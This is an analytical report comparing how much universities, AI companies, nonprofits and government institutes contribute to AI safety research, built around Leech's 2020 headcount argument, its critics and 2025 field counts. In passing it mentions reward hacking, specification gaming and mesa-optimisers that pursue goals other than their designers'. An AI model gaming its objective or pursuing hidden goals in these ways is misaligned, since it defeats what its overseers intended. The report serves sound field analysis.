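# Does academic research contribute more to AI safety than the rest of the field?

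## What is being compared?

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People work on it in universities, companies that build AI systems, nonprofit groups and government institutes. For some years they have disagreed about how much each of these contributes, especially universities. Academic research on AI is much larger than the work of safety specialists, and some of it relates to the same problems, but most of the academics who do it have other goals. Part of the disagreement is factual, but much of it comes from people using "academic", "safety" and "contribute" to mean different things.

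### The four groups

This report counts research as academic if people who work or study at universities did most of it, regardless of who funded it. This includes work from centers such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford's Center for AI Safety. The rest of the field consists of company safety teams, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic; nonprofits, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research; independent researchers; and government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluates frontier models, which are the most capable AI models of their time.

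The specialists started largely outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, modern research on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend) grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI around 2000. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought concern about alignment into academic philosophy with a 2003 paper that popularised the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical machine that causes disaster by pursuing a trivial goal. In the early 2010s, people who hoped to build highly intelligent systems for humanity's benefit joined companies such as DeepMind, which could offer more resources and research time than a university.

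In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the paper turned the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded CHAI with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 recommended by Open Philanthropy (2016), a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving.

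Most academics kept their distance for longer. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed the subject as "very fringe". By the time computer science departments became more interested, much of the work had moved outside universities, and companies and nonprofits were doing a growing share of safety research. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no department could supply. Around 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish. Some researchers who wanted to avoid both corporate and academic limits chose nonprofits such as Redwood and Apollo Research, and the government institutes were the last to enter the field.

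All of these groups publish in the same places, so a paper at an academic conference is not necessarily academic research. UK AISI took ten papers to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences (*UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers six papers by its staff at a workshop at another of these conferences.

### Two senses of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from very capable AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. The broad sense adds work on the fairness, reliability, transparency and accountability of AI systems already in use.

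A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in health care referred too few Black patients, a result that *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) places among the best-documented racial harms of AI. The study counts as AI safety research only in the broad sense, because it doesn't involve a very capable system or one that escapes control. The Future of Life Institute, a philanthropy that funds safety research, makes the same distinction in its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. It calls work to stop racial discrimination by systems that predict reoffending "valuable" but excludes it from the programme unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe.

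Philosophers have argued about which sense the field ought to adopt. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They concede that many researchers use a narrower definition, centred on catastrophes from future systems, but they object to it on practical grounds. A field's boundary affects who gets funding, who counts as an expert and whom politicians consult, so excluding bias or privacy may leave more harm in the world. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, argue that reserving "safety" for the risk of extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

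These are decent reasons to use the word broadly, but they do not show that work on one kind of harm helps with the other, and the dispute about universities depends on whether it does.

The size of the field depends heavily on whether AI safety includes AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. They labelled 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed, so including ethics roughly doubles the literature. Including it probably also favours universities in the comparison, since AI ethics grew out of academic fields such as critical theory and the social study of science.

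The evidence on how separate the two literatures are is mixed. In Roytburg and Miller's data, over 80 percent of collaborations stay within one literature. But by the same keyword scoring, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had some of both in their work, which fits Bristow and colleagues' view that the two-camp picture is a caricature.

All the definitions so far depend on what the researcher is aiming at. The best-known case for the academic contribution, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech 2020), uses a definition based on results instead. Leech, a doctoral student at the time, counted as AI safety anything that helps to solve the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. By that standard, a statistician who has never thought about AGI can contribute to safety in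 the narrow sense without belonging to the field. Whether many do is an empirical question.

### People and papers on both sides

CHAI is a university centre at Berkeley, with professors and doctoral students, but it exists because of Open Philanthropy, which funds safety work. Open Philanthropy noted that Russell did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new money, and that it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Berkeley can take credit for the research, but Open Philanthropy can fairly say that much less of it would have been done without its grant.

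Doctoral students raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Stephen Casper studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a fellow of the Future of Life Institute, whose fellowships pay tuition for five years and, in the US, UK and Canada, a $40,000 annual stipend. His papers on how to make language models misbehave in tests are academic research by the definition above, but both his funding and the requirement to work on existential risk came from the safety community.

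Some researchers work at both a university and an AI company. Since the fall of 2025, Boaz Barak has split his time between Harvard, where he holds a chair in computer science, and OpenAI, where he says he works on alignment and safety. Roger Grosse is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He also mentors through MATS, a training programme for early-career safety researchers.

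Others move from one group to another. According to his former teacher Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano worked on AI safety part-time while earning a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley, then helped start OpenAI's safety group. He led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. He is now a senior technical adviser at CAISI, and the OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board on the condition that he stays out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government post. A tally by employer would therefore put his work in a different category every few years.

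Papers can be mixed as well. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI wrote an influential 2021 definition of safety research, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote. Samples of the safety literature often don't separate academic organisations from the rest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, draws on a list of organisations that includes CHAI and an Oxford governance initiative alongside Anthropic, Redwood and UK AISI.

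Leech used the label "EA safety" for the work of MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and independent researchers. The label refers to the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the field. He guessed that "maybe a third" of this work took place at universities. To avoid counting that share twice, he classed it all as non-academic, and he also left CHAI out of the academic total.

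That was reasonable for his purpose of finding out whether people outside the safety community produce much that helps it. But it means he compared specialists, wherever they worked, with academics in neighbouring fields. Comparing universities with companies and nonprofits can give a different result from the same facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specialists produce 90 units of useful work, 30 of them at universities, and that academics in neighbouring fields produce 50. The specialists lead by 90 to 50 under Leech's grouping, but grouping the work by employer puts universities ahead by 80 to 60.

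Neither way of sorting the research is the correct one. Sorting by employer credits universities with work that might not exist without outside philanthropy, while Leech's method gives universities no credit for the supervisors, students and reputation that attracted the philanthropists.

### Past total, present rate and the next researcher

Even people who agree on which groups to compare may be answering different questions. They may be asking who has contributed most so far, who now contributes most each year, or where one more researcher or dollar would help most.

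Readers of Leech's post switched between these comparisons. Looking back, one critic said he would much rather have the specialists' contributions from the previous ten years than everyone else's. Another expected that earlier academic work in AI would prove to have helped alignment significantly, but that general academic work would help less and less unless alignment became one of its main concerns. Leech thought the trend ran the other way and that academia might eventually contribute far more than the specialists. Leech and the second critic could agree about everything up to 2020 and still give a funder opposite advice.

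The answer can depend on whether we compare total contributions or the contribution of one more researcher. Suppose that 10,000 university researchers work in fields near safety and that each adds, on average, 0.005 units of useful safety work a year, for a total of 50 units. Suppose also that 100 specialists add 0.3 units each, for a total of 30. The universities contribute more in total, but one more average specialist would add sixty times as much as one more average university researcher.

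The comparison can also change depending on whether it covers all work to date or only current yearly output. If the academics have kept up their rate for twenty years and the specialists theirs for five, their totals so far are 1,000 and 150. If the specialists then double in number with the same output per person, they produce more per year than the academics, 60 to 50, but their total is still far lower.

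An average is only a rough guide to what the next person will add. The 101st specialist may have to share a supervisor or a computing budget and so add 0.1 units rather than 0.3. In this example, that is still twenty times the average academic's 0.005, and the order would reverse only if the new specialist added less than 0.005. If the averages were closer, such crowding could be enough to reverse the order.

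More importantly, funders don't have to fund the average academic. They can fund a Berkeley student who works directly on alignment, whose output is much closer to a specialist's. So even if the typical machine-learning professor adds almost nothing to safety, the next dollar might still be best spent at a university.

### Funders, students and the claim of neglect

Funders need to know what the next dollar would achieve. When Open Philanthropy backed CHAI, it expected that an academic centre would make it easier for other researchers to learn about safety and perhaps move into it, and that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning. It did not argue that universities had contributed most. It estimated a 50 percent chance that, within two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

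Some funders think that adding a researcher to the wrong organisation does harm. The Future of Life Institute judges it a net negative when one of its fellows joins a company racing to build AGI, even on the safety team, unless the company pushes for strong binding regulation. Fellows who take such a job within two years must agree to give half of their gross pay to charity. Anyone who shares the institute's judgement will not be persuaded that company safety teams do good by how much research they produce.

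For students, the question is about their own contribution, which depends on what would have happened without them. Transformer reported that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and admission is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Whoever takes a place there displaces another applicant, probably a good one, so the gain to safety is only the difference between what the two would contribute. The same is true of a crowded doctoral programme or a sought-after job at a company.

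Another claim is that AI safety is neglected. When few people work on a problem, the easier discoveries are still there to be made, so each newcomer counts for more. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Such figures helped persuade Leech that he should work on safety, though he came to think they were too low. A 2018 tally by Seb Farquhar put spending at $9.09 million but, according to a footnote, left out anyone working on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than safety. The dispute is over whether to count these people.

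If academics count, AI safety is less neglected than it seemed. Leech still doubted that this should change its priority, because even the larger field is tiny compared with the investment in making AI more capable. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that most causes get unplanned help from neighbouring research, so AI safety should rank lower only if it gets more of this help than other causes do. Another reader remarked that nobody considers animal welfare well served just because many academics study animals. Leech accepted that equal help for every cause would leave their ranking unchanged, but he thought the absolute amount still mattered because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join them.

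## How does the argument from the size of academia work?

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech's 2020 post, quantifies the argument from size. Leech looked for a lower bound on how much academics in neighbouring fields help the safety community, and concluded that their help was at least of the same order of magnitude as the specialists' own work. He was confident that the contribution was notable, but had little confidence in any particular figure. The post came fourth in the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum prize for July 2020, though the judge who wrote up the award was unsure what to think of its conclusions.

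### The premises

The argument has three premises. The safety community is small, even compared with a single academic subfield. Research on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, overlaps with research on short-term safety, meaning how to make existing systems safe. Short-term safety research also overlaps with research on long-term safety, the problem of controlling AGI. If all three are true, some ordinary AI research helps with controlling AGI whether or not anyone intends it to, and counting only safety specialists understates the effort going into the problem.

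Leech used several overlapping lists to measure the size of the community. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, and as far as he knew, 37 of them worked on alignment full-time. An annual review by a forum writer called Larks covered about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019. The AI Watch database listed 778 people, but many were inactive or worked on other global risks. By comparison, Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI.

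Work on capabilities and work on short-term safety overlap. For example, if a little noise in a camera image makes a system mistake one object for another, fixing the fault makes the system both safer and better at recognising objects. Transparency, by which Leech means giving people more direct access to the goals and properties of a trained system, matters for AGI as well. He counted it as a core mechanism in six of the eleven proposals for aligning AGI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

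Whether short-term safety research helps with AGI is much more controversial. Leech's claim that it does is the "mid-term safety hypothesis", which he stated in two forms:

- **Weak form:** at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning AGI.
- **Very weak form:** at least some work on current systems will probably help to align AGI in some way, even if no technique transfers directly.

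The weak form depends on AGI being fairly similar to current systems. It is most plausible if AGI is "prosaic", meaning developers build it by scaling up existing methods, because a technique for correcting a small neural network might then work on a very large one. Leech also drew on a 2020 survey by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who pointed out that an AI system could be unstoppable without being as capable as a person in every respect. If such systems can cause a catastrophe, dangerous systems may be more like today's than the term AGI suggests.

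The very weak form could be true even if AGI worked on completely new principles. Researchers might use current systems to help align AGI, or work on current systems might build up the field and convince sceptics that there is a problem. When Leech talked to sceptical specialists, it helped to have Victoria Krakovna's list of cases of "specification gaming", in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

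As evidence that experts took the hypothesis seriously, Leech named eight researchers who seemed to rely on it, including Krueger and Paul Christiano. He was guessing from their public statements and had not polled them. He also wrote that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine-learning agenda. But Rob Bensinger of MIRI confirmed in the comments that the institute had done little on that agenda, and Leech flagged the correction in his post.

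The weak form hardly needs expert support, since a single transferable result would make it true. But it is a poor basis for a claim about size, because "at least some" overlap could be close to zero, and the conclusion about academia requires a larger overlap.

### The formula

To estimate the overlap, Leech split academic AI research into parts:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of academic AI research that is about capabilities.
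- S is the share that is about short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety. It is a single quantity and does not mean C times S.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety.

The product C × CS × SL is the part of capabilities research that helps with short-term safety and, through it, with AGI. S × SL is the part of short-term safety research that helps with AGI. Adding them gives the relevant share, and multiplying that by the number of academics gives how many of them do relevant work.

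Leech put his guesses for the four letters in a linked model rather than in the post, and asked readers to substitute their own. The model uses Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The results varied so widely that he warned against trusting the averages.

SL is especially difficult because it combines many kinds of research in one number. Leech took his list of relevant areas from Critch and Krueger's survey. The list included parts of algorithmic fairness and "safe handovers", which he equated with corrigibility, roughly the property of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. He conceded that the areas were not equally relevant and that he did not know how to weight them. Critch partly addressed this in a follow-up to the survey, which assessed existing research areas by how much they might help to reduce existential risk.

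The last step discounts neighbouring academic work by 80 percent, so that a unit of it counts for a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed at AGI. Leech gave several reasons for a discount. Academics spend a great deal of time on paperwork and have incentives to publish quickly and conform. They also tend to stress only the good effects of their work, and many believe in publishing everything, even results that might be dangerous. AI safety may also be too young to have the settled methods that ordinary science depends on.

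He thought the 80 percent discount was very high and chose it for the sake of argument. He also ignored some of academia's advantages, such as its many senior researchers, its influence on policy and students, and its access to government funding. He left out non-technical academics, industry, and the most prominent university safety centres. These choices make the estimate more conservative, but the omissions may not make up the difference if the discount should be much larger than 80 percent.

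### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Leech's. Suppose that 90,000 academics work on AI, that 90 percent of their research is on capabilities (C = 0.90) and that 3 percent is on short-term safety (S = 0.03). Suppose too that a tenth of the capabilities research overlaps with short-term safety (CS = 0.10), and that a tenth of short-term safety research overlaps with long-term safety (SL = 0.10). Then:

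relevant share = (0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10) + (0.03 × 0.10) = 0.009 + 0.003 = 0.012

The academics counted here make up 1.2 percent of the field, or 1,080 people. After the 80 percent discount, they contribute as much as 216 direct workers. If the safety community has 100 direct workers, the academics contribute a little over twice as much as it does.

The two sides are equal when 1,080 × (1 − discount) = 100, which gives a discount of about 91 percent. Leech valued a unit of the academics' relevant work at 20 percent of a unit of direct work, and they lose their lead if it is worth less than about 9 percent.

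Changing one assumption at a time, and keeping the discount at 80 percent, gives these results:

| Change to the example | Academic contribution, in direct workers |
|---|---|
| None | 216 |
| 84,000 academics | 202 |
| 103,000 academics | 247 |
| No overlap between capabilities and short-term safety (CS = 0) | 54 |
| Overlap between short-term and long-term safety of 1 percent (SL = 0.01) | 22 |

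Academia's size makes the argument persuasive, but varying that size within Leech's range has little effect on the answer. The overlaps matter far more. Both parts of the formula contain SL, so cutting SL to a tenth cuts the whole contribution to a tenth.

With 90,000 academics and 100 direct workers, the academics contribute more in total if the average academic does more than 1/900 as much for AGI safety as a direct worker. In the original example, the average academic does about 1/400 as much, so the academics contribute more. With SL at 0.01, the figure is about 1/4,000, so they contribute less. All three fractions sound small enough to be plausible, and it is hard to choose between them by intuition.

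The number of direct workers is uncertain too. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated that there were about 400, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and that three quarters of them did technical research. If we put those 300 technical researchers into the example and change nothing else, they lead the academics by 300 to 216, but this is not a fair update because the number of academics working on AI presumably grew as well. As part of his estimate, Hilton also adapted Leech's method to his own definitions and got a range of 125 to 1,848 full-time equivalents in technical safety.

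Someone who thinks that academics rarely help with AGI because they are working on other things can choose a low SL or a high discount, but choosing both for that reason counts the same doubt twice. Leech relied on the overlaps to cover the effect of "actually trying to solve the problem", and he wasn't sure that they could.

### A check against known ideas

If academics in neighbouring fields contribute as much as the specialists, it should be possible to name some of their contributions. Leech found nine examples in what he called a cursory check.

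Some were theories of ideal agents. AIXI (2000) is a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A Gödel machine (2003) is a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Leech also listed Michael Wooldridge's work on the game theory and social choice theory of artificial agents.

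Others were ways for a machine to learn from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Leech dated to 2004–2016, a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. In imitation learning, it copies what a person does. He listed TAMER (2009), in which a person trains a system by reacting to what it does, and active reward learning (2014), in which the system chooses what to ask a person about, under active learning.

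He also included empowerment (2005), a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe, and adversarial training (2015), in which researchers train a system on inputs designed to make it fail. The ninth example was Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which was working on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition of AI safety that depends on what a project aims to do, and much of this list would probably not meet it. Leech counts this work because he includes anything that helps.

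He then used Larks's review to count the specialists' work in 2019, and found about 50 paper-sized pieces, leaving out MIRI's private research. Two seemed to him more significant than anything on his academic list. One was Comprehensive AI Services, which describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services instead of a single agent. The other was the work on mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that pursue their own goals, which may differ from the goal their designers trained them on.

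Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought that Leech's examples undermined the argument. Leech had found nine academic results from two decades, and then two from the safety community in a single year that seemed more important, which did not fit his claim about how productive the two groups were. Leech replied that he had only happened to come across the nine, and that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more. He would have liked a systematic collection of the insights behind alignment research but hadn't had time to make one.

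Leech's list shows that people outside the safety community have produced ideas that safety researchers use, so the academic contribution is above zero. It cannot show that the contribution is large, because Leech had no comparable list for the specialists and no measure of importance except his own judgement. A member of the safety community may also find it easier to see the importance of work written for that community.

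The example also depends on which work we count as academic. Eric Drexler wrote Comprehensive AI Services at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so one of the two results that Shlegeris cited against academia came from a university.

### Do researchers have to be trying?

Shlegeris objected mainly that alignment probably needs very focused attention. He expected research with other aims to help little with some of the core problems. He thought there was about a 30 percent chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, and thought it more likely that the discount was too small.

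He suggested working out the discount from results. He guessed that the safety community does about 70 percent of the work, weighted by its value. In the worked example, 100 direct workers would then account for 70 percent of the total, and the other 1,080 people would be worth about 43 direct workers, which implies a discount of about 96 percent. Leech agreed that weighting by value was clearly better than counting heads, and asked whether anyone had reviewed alignment research in that way.

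Shlegeris's estimate of 70 percent is one person's judgement, and he works in the community that it favours. Someone could also accept the estimate and still think that most valuable safety work comes from universities. Leech had guessed that a third of the safety community's work took place at universities. If that third is of average value, and if academics did all of the remaining 30 percent, universities account for about 53 percent of the total (30 plus a third of 70). Shlegeris was arguing against undirected research, which is not the same as research at universities.

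Other readers were less certain about the size of the discount. One, who signed as Vojta, asked how much less useful a person's work on a relevant topic is if they don't know that AI might threaten human existence. He could imagine a loss of only 10 percent, but would not have been too surprised by 98 percent. In the example, the academics would be worth 972 direct workers with a 10 percent discount and 22 with a 98 percent discount.

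Formal methods, a branch of computer science, illustrate why a researcher's aim might matter so much. Researchers use them to prove that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program should do. But as a commenter on Leech's post pointed out, nobody has an exact specification for recognising kittens, let alone for not manipulating people. Much of the academic work adapts the proof techniques to neural networks and leaves the specification to someone else. The commenter thought the techniques wouldn't be much use for safety until alignment researchers had specified the properties they care about. Another reader was not convinced, and noted that universities such as Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were trying to combine formal methods with AI safety and that Christiano had suggested formal methods could help to avoid catastrophes.

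The answer may depend on the kind of problem. One commenter thought that progress on fundamental questions in mathematics or philosophy often comes by luck, from people who have the academic freedom to follow their interests and already have the right ideas. He thought making a particular AGI safe would be more like engineering, and that only the people building it would understand what it needed. He wrote that the Wright brothers could not have said much about the safety of a modern jet.

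Another commenter expected general research to help less and less over time, because a growing field branches into more and more directions. If alignment is not one of the main ones, a smaller share of each year's work will happen to be close to it. A well-developed field makes every nearby problem easier, but some problems are hard enough that people still have to work on them directly.

Leech took the objection seriously. He thought the question of how often scientists solve a problem by accident deserved its own post, and he allowed that the gap between average academic research and targeted research might be like the gap between the average charity and one chosen for its impact. He also saw that a single discount would be misguided if short-term and long-term safety were separate kinds of problem, because short-term research would then have almost no relevance to AGI, however much of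 it there was. In his reply to Shlegeris, he wrote that it would be good to break the AGI problem into parts and see whether indirect work is much less useful for some of them, but that his model already had enough adjustable numbers to make him nervous.

Academic habits may have some value even on the hardest problems. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that publishing papers gives researchers the tight feedback they need, and that the vagueness of the problems may be keeping excellent researchers away. Critics answer that the need to publish also leads people to choose problems they can finish quickly with current systems. Both effects seem real to some degree, but neither is enough to determine whether the discount should be closer to 80 or 96 percent.

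Vojta drew a practical conclusion that doesn't depend on settling this. If a researcher's aim matters a great deal, getting more academics to work on safety for the right reasons would help a lot. In the worked example, all the undirected academic research contributes as much as 216 direct workers. Persuading 216 of the 90,000 academics (fewer than one in 400) to work directly on AGI safety would add the same amount again, if they did it as well as the existing specialists.

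### Research that also advances capabilities

Another objection is that academic research may do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. A commenter on Leech's post argued that what matters is whether a piece of research speeds up capabilities or safety more. He thought that almost all of the safety community's work favours safety, while most academic AI research is neutral or favours capabilities. Leech similarly admits, as a caveat, that one more academic would probably advance capabilities more than alignment.

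This is a serious problem for the worked example because the formula counts the benefit from capabilities researchers with relevant work but no harm from the rest. Of the 1,080 people with relevant work, 810 come from capabilities research, and they are 1 percent of the 81,000 academics in that category. After the discount, the 810 are worth 162 direct workers. If faster progress in capabilities is harmful, and the average capabilities researcher does one five-hundredth as much harm as a direct worker does good, the total harm equals the good done by 162 direct workers. That cancels the entire benefit from capabilities research and leaves the academics with a contribution worth 54 direct workers, about half that of the actual direct workers.

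Whether to subtract the harm depends on why we are asking. A safety researcher looking for useful work that already exists can ignore it, because the capabilities researchers will carry on regardless. A funder deciding whether to pay for more of them has to count it, because the funding would increase the harm as well as the benefit.

Leech answered that reducing investment in capabilities seems prohibitively hard, but that a large and respected academic field of alignment could replace some capabilities work. This is a good argument for more academics working on alignment, but it does little to support the claim about academics in neighbouring fields, most of whom would still be working on capabilities.

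A better reply is that the two kinds of progress are hard to separate. Leech quoted the researcher Ben Garfinkel's example of a robot that cleans houses. Suppose its designers simply reward it for removing dust. The robot might throw away valuable objects because they are dusty, or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want it in their home, so the designers have to solve a small alignment problem before they have a useful product. Garfinkel found this encouraging because it gives companies a strong economic reason to work on alignment.

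Leech was less sure, because methods that are good enough for a weak system might fail on a powerful one, and by making products usable they could also speed up the development of more capable systems. The example also raises a problem for the specialists, who have worked on better ways to give machines goals. If the lack of such methods is what keeps laboratories from building useful robots, this work advances capabilities too. That would make it harder to claim that almost all of the community's research favours safety, though the research may still favour safety more than the average academic paper does.

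Leech cited an estimate that university researchers had produced perhaps 80 percent of the insights behind the AI capabilities of the time. He took this as a sign that academics get things done once they take up a subject, even if their institutions seem ill-suited to it. But the estimate is at least as good a reason to worry that academics will keep advancing AI capabilities.

### Neglected causes and neglected parts

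Ben Todd had replied that most causes get help from neighbouring research, but he did not think this made the estimates pointless. Unplanned help should matter more for causes that look very small, so counting it probably makes AI safety seem less neglected relative to climate change, though perhaps not relative to global priorities research, which is also small.

His organisation, 80,000 Hours, had already faced this problem with ageing. Few researchers try to prevent ageing directly, but a lot of biomedical research bears on it and has probably produced most of the progress so far. The organisation usually counts only direct effort when it scores how neglected a problem is. It then adjusts the score for solvability, reasoning that extra direct effort will make less difference if most of the progress comes from elsewhere. If Leech is right about academia, AI safety could keep its high score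 for neglect but lose points for solvability.

A large total amount of research can also leave some necessary problems neglected. One commenter distinguished between parts of AI safety that can replace each other and parts that are all necessary. Debate and amplification, for example, are two approaches to a similar task. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, and in amplification, people use AI assistants to supervise a more capable system. If one approach succeeds, it matters less that nobody worked on the other. But a safe AGI probably has to be both robust and aligned, so extra robustness research cannot make up for a shortage of alignment research. The same may be true of outer alignment (training a system on the right goal) and inner alignment (making sure the trained system pursues that goal).

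Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers have put 200 units of work into robustness and 10 into inner alignment, and that overall safety is proportional to the product of the two. Another 10 units of robustness work would improve safety by 5 percent, while another 10 units of inner alignment work would double it. If academics had done all of the robustness research and nothing else, they would have done over 90 percent of the work, but safety would still be zero without the specialists' work on inner alignment.

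Leech replied that he had never meant to suggest that direct work was unnecessary, and that progress on one part without the other might even be harmful, for example if researchers became much better at specifying goals but could not tell whether a system had adopted them. This point probably weakens the comparison more than the dispute over the discount does, because a headcount works only if all useful work can be added together. If some of it cannot, there may be no single number for how much each side contributes.

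### The forecast and Leech's later verdict

Leech thought the trend mattered even more than the level in 2020. Over ten years, safety had moved from the fringe of the internet into leading universities. Well-known AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio supported it, although many of its prominent supporters offered only verbal approval. In Leech's experience, junior academics were much more favourable than senior ones. He expected the economic incentive to solve such problems to grow as AI systems became more powerful. If all this continued, ordinary motives such as prestige could eventually lead academics to produce far more safety research than the specialists did. He warned that this depended on luck, on people not deciding too early that the problem was solved, and on AGI not arriving very soon.

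*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* makes a similar forecast. It suggests that a doctorate might become more worthwhile because an academic career in alignment would be easier, but less worthwhile because academic-style safety research would be less neglected.

A commenter on Leech's post agreed with the forecast only if it covered industry as well as academia, and thought it plausible that industry would get involved and academia never would. Leech had left industry out, partly because companies published only about a tenth as many AI papers as academics did. Another commenter, who was introducing AI models into hospital radiology clinics, thought leaving out industry missed a great deal of work. His team had to build extra models to catch unusual images and to check that a scan showed the right part of the body. He expected every large company that used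 machine learning to have similar problems and strong commercial reasons to solve them, whether or not it published the results.

Leech came to agree that industry would be the bigger player in safety, as it was in capabilities. Companies' growing share of safety research fits this view, and Transformer describes a similar shift in language models. A university could have afforded the research that led to GPT, but OpenAI did it first, in 2018. So the growth Leech expected may well come from outside the safety community, but not from universities.

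After reading the comments, Leech wrote of his post that "Overall I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." That seems right if the argument is only that some academic work helps with AGI and that academia is too large to ignore. Even his critics accepted most of that. But the claim that academics contribute at least as much as the specialists depends on the numbers. Leech said the model could be extremely useful if someone replaced the headcount with any measure of how much people achieve on the real problem.

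## How many people and papers come from each side?

Leech wanted a measure of what researchers achieve, but since 2020 people have mostly produced better counts of researchers and papers, plus some data on citations. These figures can't show how much each side contributes, though they do correct several guesses in the argument from size.

### The 2025 headcount

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, puts the figures at about 600 and 500. These are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one.

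He listed about 70 technical organisations and looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He then made what he called an intuitive guess at how many FTEs each had. After he removed a duplicate entry, his estimates for the organisations still active in 2025 added up to 604 FTEs.

University groups are on the list as organisations in their own right, often under the name of the professor who runs them. The largest is Stanford's Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs, followed by David Krueger's group with 15 and David Bau's interpretability group with 12. Sixteen active entries are recognisably university groups, and adding them up gives this division:

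| Employer | Technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| UK AISI | 50 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups, training programmes and others | 333 | 55% |

So even on a list of safety specialists, universities employ more people than the four large AI companies. Leech guessed that a third of the specialists' work was done at universities, which is somewhat higher than this. Universities make up a smaller share of the non-technical list, where four centres at Georgetown, Cambridge and Stanford account for 53 of 489 FTEs. Even that figure may be too high, because a member of staff at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 of the 53, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very powerful AI.

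Several readers thought the technical count was too low. One noticed that McAleese's figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the old edition to over 100 in the new one, apparently because he kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continues, the reader reasoned, the true current number is 50 to 100 percent higher than McAleese's figure, or about 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time and had also changed his model. In the new model, every organisation has its present size from its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. That inflates the early years and explains some of the revision without implying that the 2025 figure is wrong.

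Others questioned the company figures. One reader believed that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that Anthropic's number was so small. McAleese agreed that he could be underestimating both, and that he might have left out many employees who work on safety only some of the time.

The most important objection to McAleese's figure came from a reader who works on technical safety at a university. He pointed out that the figure covers only people at AI safety organisations. Plenty of academics work on safety, some more or less full-time, without calling themselves safety researchers or belonging to any group on the list. McAleese agreed, giving the example of a researcher who splits the week between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods, and who is not included in his total.

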